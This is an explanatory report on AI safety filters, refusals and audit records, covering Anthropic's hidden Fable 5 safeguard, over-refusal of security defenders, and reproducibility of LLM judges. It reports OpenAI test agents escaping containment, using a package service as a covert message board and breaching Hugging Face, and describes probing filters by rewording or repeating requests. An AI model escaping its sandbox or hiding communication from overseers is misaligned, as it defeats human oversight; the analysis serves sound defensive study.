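Meta's cross-check programme reduced the risk of mistaken removals by leaving a listed user's post online until more people had reviewed it. Ordinary users did not have this protection. According to the Oversight Board, the extra review took more than five days on average, so a post that broke the rules could stay up while it attracted most of its readers. The Board concluded that the programme appeared to be structured more around business concerns than Meta's stated commitment to human rights.

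Meta hadn't tracked whether cross-check led to more accurate decisions than its ordinary review, so it couldn't show how much of the programme's effect came from correcting mistakes and how much from treating influential users more leniently. It could have tested this by asking reviewers to judge a sample of the same posts without knowing who wrote them.

The Board made 32 recommendations, including clearer criteria for the lists and more openness about who was on them. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 26 at least in part, but it declined to publicly label the accounts that received this protection. Outsiders would therefore still be unable to tell whether a particular post had gone through the usual process.

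### When the alarm was right

People who have seen many false alarms can mistake a real one for a false one. Attackers broke into 3CX, a supplier of business phone systems, and inserted malicious code into an update to its desktop phone application. When security products began to flag the update in March 2023, some customers took the alerts for false positives.

The customers had reasons for their mistake, since the application came from a supplier they trusted and carried its valid digital signature. "Ignore alarms about signed updates from known suppliers" would be a reasonable shadow rule on most days, but it would have failed here because a signature proves only who released the software, and the supplier had unknowingly released the attackers' code. A permanent exception for the application would have suppressed alarms from the only control that had detected the attack.

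The American retailer Target had made a similar mistake ten years earlier. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that it installed a $1.6 million detection system a few months before attackers stole its customers' card data in 2013. The system detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to the company's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest, but don't establish, that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off, as security centres commonly do when they fear a false alarm will interrupt the business.

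## Case reports from 2026: hidden safeguards and defenders who switched models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not see one of the model's guardrails operating, unlike the alarm at Target, which staff could see but nobody acted on.

### A safeguard that weakened answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Extra classifiers made Fable 5 suitable for the public. They screened for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on developing the most advanced language models. On launch day, 9 June, interventions for the first three categories were visible. For example, flagged cybersecurity and biology requests went to the older Opus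 4.8, and Anthropic's apps showed a notice.

The safeguard on AI development did not notify users when it took effect. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, Fable 5 would still answer requests about AI development, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three methods for doing this: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction ("steering vectors"), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

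A transformation log would show a changed prompt, but the other two methods leave the text unchanged. To reveal those, a log would need to record that the intervention was active, and only Anthropic could have made that entry. A customer who saved every prompt and answer would have found only a poor answer that looked like an ordinary mistake.

### The argument over hiding it

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes protests within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage" and thought they strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads a research group, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone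 else.

Some critics accepted the restriction and objected only to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* said Anthropic could legitimately stop others from using Fable to develop frontier models, even if the motive was partly commercial, but called the original policy a serious mistake. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

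The argument against hiding a safeguard is that users then have to doubt every answer that might have triggered it, not just the requests that were visibly blocked. A researcher who gets bad advice about training a model can't tell whether Fable made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer, and can't report a false positive without knowing it occurred. This doubt was reasonable for people who worked near the subject the safeguard targeted. But that subject was narrow, so critics who concluded that no answer was trustworthy overstated the problem for most users.

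In its defence, quoted in a follow-up post by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who sees each block can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, and so learn where the boundary lies. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

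This is an advantage, but Anthropic published no error rates, so readers can't tell how large it was. Users couldn't complain about hidden mistakes, so Anthropic would have had to find them itself by reviewing samples. Rivals could also have looked for signs of weakening by comparing Fable's answers with another model's.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

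A comment under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes a request that went to Opus 4.8 while the user was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user apparently lost little, since the work was good enough that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without a notification.

### Where 0.03% and 0.05% come from

In the original system card, Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison quotes the sentence, and Goldman gives the same figure in *Fortune*. Noqta's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Fable 5's Hidden Safeguards After Developer Backlash* (2026) gives 0.05% of tasks but credits *Fortune*, so the higher figure looks like an error. Anthropic removed its estimate from the revised card when it replaced the safeguard.

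Noqta also reports that the word "Hello" from one researcher and "cancer" from another triggered "silent fallbacks". But users would have had trouble identifying a silent intervention, so these examples probably came from the visible checks.

Readers can learn little even from the correct figure about how the safeguard affected the people concerned. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations. If they together sent 0.1% of Anthropic's traffic, the safeguard would have weakened 30% of their answers. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of the traffic, it would have weakened 3%. The estimate also counts every intervention, justified or not, so readers can't use it to work out how many were justified.

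Averages also obscure the effect of the visible safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no model switch. But in its own test on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of attempts triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8's replacement answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

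| Treatment of refused questions | Overall index | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's answer counts | 75.14% | 93.18% |
| Refusal counts as a failure | 74.92% | 55.56% |

The safeguards made almost no difference to the overall index. The last column matters more to a chemist, although even there Opus 4.8 answered most of the refused questions correctly.

### What users learn as of December 2026

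With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's apps still announce each switch and name the model that answered. The API returns a refusal with a stop reason by default, and developers have to set up any switch themselves. The refusal carries the code for a successful web request, so a program that checks only for technical errors won't detect it.

When the apps switch a conversation to the Opus model, it stays on that model until the user changes it back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation so they can edit the message or choose the weaker model themselves.

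Anthropic says in its help article that editing the previous message often helps. This advice is less useful when the trigger was text the user didn't type, such as a passage in an attached file. The article doesn't explain how to identify the passage, so a user who attached 12 documents might have to remove them one at a time to find the cause.

If Anthropic pointed to the passage, it would help honest users fix the problem or report a mistake, but it would also help attackers probe the filter. Anthropic could limit this risk by identifying the passage only to customers whose identity it has checked.

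A false positive can also cost money. To make coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those blocked by its biology and AI-development classifiers. It says these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage.

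### Fewer biology blocks, but no miss rate

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it replaced the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new examples.

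In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Users should see far fewer when they ask about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the safeguard, so Anthropic doesn't consider Fable usable for professional biology research.

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reported an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which is probably the August improvement rather than a new one.

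Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate, and readers can't calculate one from the 85% figure. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 150. If the new one still catches all ten, the share of flags that are correct rises from 1% to 6.7%. If it catches only five, the other five reach the stronger model, but the share of correct flags still rises, to 3.3%, and harmless users notice the same improvement.

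The launch system card describes tests in which outsiders tried to break the cybersecurity safeguards, including work by the UK's AI Security Institute and a programme that paid people to find weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Those tests covered the launch version, so they don't show how the later, more permissive versions perform.

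### Hugging Face loses its analysts' tools

False blocks matter more when someone is working under time pressure. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack began with a malicious dataset and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

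The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct what the attacker had done. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained malicious code and large numbers of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it without the original developer's servers or filters.

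Hugging Face said the analysis took hours with AI agents instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to test such a model before they need one, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It reported the problem to the providers.

The disclosure doesn't name the models that refused. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), which draws on a later technical post by Hugging Face, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Neither account gives the number of blocked requests or the time lost, so the case shows that guardrails can obstruct an urgent investigation but not how often they do.

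Hugging Face's switch was a workaround, but the company announced it publicly, unlike the nurses with barcodes on doorframes. The providers' own logs would have contained only a series of refusals and then no further requests, just as they would if the guardrails had deterred an attacker. Without the company's feedback, the providers would have had no reason to count these refusals as mistakes.

### The earlier alerts at OpenAI

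The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off when the agents escaped from the test environment to look for solutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI's more detailed technical report, staff investigated the alerts but didn't recognise how serious they were.

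| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a software package service as a message board, and forbidden internet access | The observation didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test, but decided the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert after the package service had failed | Found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
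| 7 July | – | Resumed the tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

The 5 July alert got a substantial response, but staff treated the problem mainly as a weakness in one service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied about containment. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

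A shared incident record might have helped. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service to communicate, but this wasn't apparent to the leaders in charge on 5 July. A record linking the May observation, the June alert and the July failure would have shown them a pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But the people on call in June had traced the activity to its source and still let the test run, so they also needed a clear rule for when to stop a test.

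### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all of them had a legitimate purpose.

| Kind of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
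| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so these rates are not estimates for current products. They also measure the models' own trained refusals, not the decisions of separate classifiers like Fable's. Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, so the share of students who were refused outright was probably lower.

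Hugging Face's log was full of attack code, and the students' logs may have contained much less, which could explain why none of the students' log-analysis prompts were refused while Hugging Face's were. Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers rephrased refused prompts to leave out any mention of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try.

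The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation. Its other percentages imply that this group had only about ten prompts, so the figure is very uncertain.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make them falsely. An unsupported claim is weak evidence of permission, but treating honest defenders with more suspicion for making one is unhelpful. More detailed wording won't solve this, because an attacker can copy it.

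Newer figures are scarce and measure different things. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity test questions at launch. Those questions didn't come from defenders at work, and Anthropic has since loosened both filters. Anthropic still warns users in its help article to expect high rates of switching even for routine cybersecurity tasks.

### Security vendors spread their bets

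Security software vendors now build products that can switch models when one refuses. According to TechTarget, the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July 2026, proposes keeping a security centre's data and controls separate from the AI model so that the model is easy to replace. At ExtraHop, a threat detection company, many models refused to investigate a known weakness in Windows. Most completed the work after staff described the task differently, but one major model refused every version.

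In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. He argues that guardrails slow defenders down while attackers choose models without them. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument less than it first appears to, because the attackers were a company's own test agents, not criminals who had sought an unrestricted model.

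These companies have a commercial interest in the argument, because a vendor whose product works with any model can present refusals as a reason to buy it. The same applies to Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, who told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. But customers also have other reasons to use several models. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of vulnerabilities, and the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

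Switching after every refusal also weakens the protection. Suppose three models each refuse 12.2% of legitimate requests and 95% of harmful ones, and their mistakes are independent. A system that tries all three before giving up blocks only 0.2% of legitimate requests, but it lets through 14% of harmful ones, compared with 5% for a single model. In practice, similar words may trigger refusals in all three models, so the gain for honest users would be smaller. If the last model has no guardrail, the system blocks nothing.

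Switching models automatically after a refusal may be acceptable in a security centre that controls who can use the system. It is riskier when an AI agent makes the requests, because the files it analyses come from attackers and may contain hidden instructions. If one model refuses to follow them, the software could pass them to a more compliant one. An operator could reduce this risk by allowing automatic switching only for specified tasks, such as reading malware without running it, and requiring a person's approval for the rest. The log should also keep the first refusal, so that later readers don't see only the second model's agreement.

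### Problems a log can't solve

| Problem | What a better record could do | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's hidden safeguard | Identify the answers it weakened | A more accurate classifier, to avoid weakening the wrong ones |
| A block caused by an attached file | Point to the passage | A judgement about whether the passage is dangerous |
| Harmless biology questions blocked at launch | Show which kinds of question the filter kept blocking | New rules and retraining |
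| Hugging Face's blocked investigation | Show that the provider's filter, not a technical fault, stopped the work | A way to verify that the requests came from defenders |

Hugging Face already knew that guardrails had blocked its requests, so a fuller explanation would have saved it little time. A filter that was better at distinguishing requests to analyze an attack from requests to carry one out might have helped. But defenders and attackers sometimes make the same request. Someone removing a piece of malware and someone improving it may both ask how it stays hidden, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone.

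Providers have begun to check users' identities. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models, and the company runs a similar programme for life scientists. Defenders would need to apply before an attack, since they can't wait for approval during one.

Verification also has to cover what happens after approval. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using real users' credentials they had found on the internet. If a provider relaxed its filter for every verified account, an attacker with a stolen login would get the same freedom as the defender.

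## Measurements of whether a verdict can be reproduced

An operator who doubts a verdict, such as one of the refusals Hugging Face received, can run the recorded input through the filter again. The meaning of a changed verdict depends on what the operator held fixed. Researchers have measured four kinds of repetition, and their results are easy to confuse because most are percentages of verdicts that changed.

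| Kind of repetition | What stays the same | What can differ | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Text, policy, model version and settings | Only the computation | The filter reads the customer's saved message twice |
| Rewording | Text and model version | The wording of the policy | "Mask account numbers" becomes "Hide any account number" |
| Regeneration | The customer's request | The answer under review | The assistant replies again, and a filter checks the new reply |
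| Later retesting | Text and policy | The model behind the same name | The December message goes through the filter again in March |

Most of the studies test judges, which are language models that grade text. Some judges label a text safe or unsafe, much as a guardrail that reads a policy does. Others pick the better of two answers, so they are less directly comparable to guardrails.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same verdict

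A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, the software always chooses the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same text.

But the scores can change slightly, because each depends on sums of many numbers and the computer rounds as it adds. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

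Providers process requests from many customers in batches. The size of a batch can change how the hardware splits up the sums, and therefore the order of the additions. The bank could send the same message twice and get slightly different scores because other customers were sending more requests the second time.

Rounding differences rarely matter when one token is much more likely than the others. But if "mask" is only slightly more likely than "allow", a rounding difference can reverse their order. When a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, a near-tie can occur at any token, and everything after it may then differ.

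*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a demonstration by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A large open-weight model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. When the software did the arithmetic the same way regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. According to *GYROval*, settings that force repeatable output reduce the number of requests a server can handle by about a third, and commercial interfaces don't guarantee repeatability.

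Customers can't always request temperature zero either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting when the researchers used the model through AWS.

### Regrading the same text

Some judges are very consistent when they regrade saved text. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each saved response to a harmful request five times. All five grades agreed in 98.67% of cases. Only 5.5% to 12.5% of the full responses from each model counted as unsafe, so many of the rest may have been plain refusals that were easy to grade.

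In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two answers was safer and repeated the questions at temperature zero. Most of the models changed almost none of their verdicts, but three older models, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 3.1% to 5.7% of theirs.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for security weaknesses in "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. The model's verdicts changed between runs at temperature zero on 11 of 200 skills (5.5%).

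Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the most detailed of these tests. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared each pair of saved answers ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed model version. The table gives the chance that two runs disagreed about an item, for two general quality benchmarks.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
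| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages combine many stable items with a few very unstable ones. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of items. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which is not far from the 50% that coin tosses would give. A reviewer who reruns a doubtful verdict once therefore learns little from the second answer.

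Ayyagari didn't isolate the causes. Besides batching, the causes might include differences between machines and the way some models send each input to only some of their parts. The platform may also have reused a few stored answers, in which case the true rates would be higher.

Overall scores can stay nearly the same even when many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated the comparison unchanged. On average, the verdicts on 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. The overall scores in three runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, verdicts on 56 prompts moved towards one model and verdicts on 49 moved towards the other.

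The 21.2% comes from comparing two closely matched models and counts a shift from a slight preference to a tie as a change, so it shouldn't be read as an error rate for safety filters. When the result of an earlier run was an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% when it was a strong preference for one answer.

But a guardrail's daily totals could hide the same problem. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of commercial and open filters, ran OpenAI's moderation service five times on the same prompts. The service detected 74.1% of the harmful ones, and this rate varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. A rate this stable helps an operator plan staffing, but the service may not have caught the same prompts each time.

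Verdicts seem easier to reproduce when the judge gives only a label. In Yorke's experiment, rerunning label-only setups changed 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when the judge reasoned first. This fits the explanation above, since a shorter output leaves fewer chances for a near-tie. However, the label-only instructions also left out other guidance, and the share of tie verdicts rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An operator who drops the reasoning to make verdicts repeatable may also change the verdicts.

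### Rewording the policy or the text

Liu and colleagues also tried three wordings of the instructions for finding weaknesses in skills. Verdicts changed on 18 of the 200 skills, or 9.0%. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, because each new wording required a new run.

The verdict changed for 22 skills (11%) in at least one of the tests, and for seven in both. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, we would expect only about one skill to change in both. Some skills therefore seem to be borderline cases, where almost any disturbance can change the verdict.

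Yorke reran each set of instructions to separate the effect of changing them from the variation between runs. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, but rerunning the old and new instructions unaltered changed about 20% on average. The new instructions therefore accounted for only about 6.7 percentage points. An operator who compares one run before a policy rewrite with one run after could blame the rewrite for changes that would have happened anyway.

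In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated 356 requests and answers from English into five other languages. They then asked six LLM judges whether each answer was safe, keeping the policy the same throughout. One group of requests concerned violence and similar harms, and the other involved automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

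For the second group, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time. Chance could explain most of that agreement, because a judge that labeled 99 in 100 answers safe at random would match itself about 98% of the time. Command-A scored only 0.09 out of 1 on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' measure of agreement beyond chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.46 on this group and 0.80 on the requests about violence.

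GPT-4o mini gave every answer in the second group the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its agreement was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only judge that called most of these answers unsafe. An operator choosing a filter for consistency would pick GPT-4o mini, even though its verdicts on these answers couldn't be used to tell safe ones from unsafe ones.

### Regenerating the answer

Someone investigating an incident may send the user's request to the assistant again. The filter then checks a new answer, so a different verdict doesn't mean the filter is inconsistent.

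Latif and colleagues generated answers to 200 harmful requests twice at temperature zero, with the same recorded settings. At most one response in 100 was identical in both runs. The others typically matched for the first 390 to 522 characters and then diverged, as they would if a rounding difference had changed one token.

The two runs also supported opposite conclusions about safety training. In one, a model with extra training gave 20 unsafe responses and the original model gave 14. In the other, the model with extra training gave 11 and the original gave 20. The judge's 98.67% consistency came from regrading the second run's responses, so it couldn't have revealed this reversal.

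Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often four small open-weight models refused 876 harmful requests. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Even at temperature zero, the label changed at least once in five runs for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. Some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model.

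For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single test matched the result of repeated tests 92.5% of the time when data from four temperatures were pooled. The match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, so the pooled figure is too low for the first setting and too high for the second.

Responses were unstable mostly where the rules were unclear. Larsen roughly sorted the requests by topic and found that 89.3% of those about copyrighted material got unstable responses, while none of the 15 about self-harm did.

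Attackers can exploit this kind of variation by repeating a request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A reviewer who replays the request once will probably see a refusal and may conclude that the protection works.

### Retesting after updates

From July to September 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues regularly asked several commercial models to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and recorded the refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025).

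Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change that would explain the rise. But the researchers collected about ten pages per topic and tested each page once per round, so the rise may amount to only about four more refused pages.

They examined a later rise in refusals about abortion more closely by running single pages 100 times on GPT-4.1.

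| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular round | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Repeated | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Repeated | 0 |

GPT-4.1 refused the third page three times out of four in the reruns, but the regular rounds had happened to record no refusal, which shows the weakness of single tests. The reruns also show that the new refusals of the first two pages were not isolated accidents. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase, but they couldn't measure the size of the increase because they had no set of 100 runs from before it.

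A later retest may also be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model. *BELLS-O* could not repeat its measurements with Grok 4.1 Fast after xAI withdrew it, and Ayyagari lost access to an older version of Gemini in the same way. Liu and colleagues warn that a provider may also update a model without changing its version name, so the name in a log might not identify the model that gave the verdict. An operator can avoid both problems by running an open-weight filter on its own machines and keeping a copy of the model.

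### Errors that voting removes and errors that it leaves

One remedy for unstable verdicts is to run the filter several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of being wrong and the runs err independently. A majority of three is wrong if at least two runs are wrong.

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Voting works here because the filter is usually right about the message and its errors are random. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong on other kinds of messages.

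| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the filter is wrong on most runs, voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. If every run makes the same mistake, as a ten-digit pattern does with the bank's complaint references, voting doesn't change the verdict.

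A filter's average error rate doesn't show which case applies. Suppose the bank's filter is wrong 10% of the time, with 8 percentage points coming from messages it always gets wrong. Taking the majority verdict of three runs would reduce the error rate only to about 8.1%. The bank would pay for three runs and still make about four fifths of the same mistakes, most of them recorded as unanimous verdicts.

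Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found an error of this kind when they asked judges which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology almost every time, and most of the other judges also favoured it. The effect was smaller when judges compared answers from two different models, and the apology shifted the share of wins by at most 15 points.

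Combining different models helped more than rerunning one model could, because some judges didn't share the bias. Command R even preferred the version without the apology. But the best combinations were still sensitive to such wording.

Disagreement between runs can also be useful before anyone takes a vote. Jain and colleagues use it to send doubtful sentences to people. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for finding hazards in engineered systems. The tool shows disagreements between models to the engineer instead of averaging them out. Neither method would escalate a mistake that every run or model makes.

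### Why a recorded reason may not be the cause

A language model writes a rationale in the same way as any other text, one likely token after another. Nothing in this process checks that the rationale describes the computation behind the verdict. The rationale can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, and even then features of the input may already have largely settled the outcome.

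*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested whether a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict would give the same verdict after reasoning again. The researchers had it write new reasoning five times for the same input, with some randomness, and only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. They suggest that the reasoning may be largely "post-hoc", meaning that it justifies a decision the model has already reached.

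A less damaging explanation is that the five differently worded rationales may all describe the same sound reason, in which case the verdict should stay the same. A stronger test would be to change the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a false step, and check whether the verdict changes.

Dai and colleagues found that some of the reasons models gave for refusing didn't match their behaviour. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It refused to repeat a long page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its length as one reason, but it had repeated longer articles in more than 380 other cases, so length may have contributed to the refusal but can't have been sufficient.

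An auditor can test a rationale by changing the supposed cause and running the filter again. Suppose the rationale from the bank's filter is that it masked the digits because they followed the word "under". If the filter still masks them after the auditor deletes that word, the word wasn't necessary. It might still have contributed, since something else in the text could also have triggered the masking. The auditor also needs to run each version several times, because a single change of verdict might be due to chance.

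Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found the effect of apologies by changing the text and comparing verdicts. An auditor who read only the rationales could have detected it only if one of them mentioned the apology.

### What a replay can establish

For a fixed rule, replay is a strict check on the record. If the logged message and rule don't produce the logged verdict, the log has the wrong message, rule or version, or omits something that affected the result.

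A mismatch is weaker evidence of an update or a false entry when the verdict comes from a language model. At the rate Ayyagari measured for Gemini on Arena-Hard, an auditor who replayed 1,000 accurate records once each would find about 49 mismatches. Before suspecting either problem, the auditor would need to know this normal rate and rerun the mismatched items several times.

A match supports the record but can't fully confirm it, because the replay would also match if someone had replaced the customer's message with another that triggers the mask. A stored hash of the original would expose the substitution. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* keeps hashes of every prompt and response because its designers couldn't promise identical output on a second run.

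With those safeguards, replay can give an auditor good reason to believe that the log accurately describes what the filter did. It doesn't establish whether the filter's decision was right, as the example of the bank's complaint reference shows.

None of these studies measured how reviewers decide when they are shown replay results. A note such as "same verdict in 10 of 10 runs" might help reviewers focus on unstable cases, but it might also make them trust a consistent mistake, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest.

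## Designs for audit records, legal duties to keep them, and how they have been tested

Anyone who can replace a message and also rewrite its stored hash can hide the change. Designers of audit trails therefore try to make any later change to a record detectable, usually with a hash chain.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record itself and on the hash before it:

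h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the record in position i, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cover the whole record and make it practically impossible to find a different record with the same hash. For a simple example, suppose the chain starts from 0 and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the filter's score in hundredths and keeps the last two digits.

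| Record | Score | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:14, mask | 62 | 7 × 0 + 62 = 62 | 62 |
| 2. 10:15, allow | 47 | 7 × 62 + 47 = 481 | 81 |
| 3. 10:16, mask | 58 | 7 × 81 + 58 = 625 | 25 |

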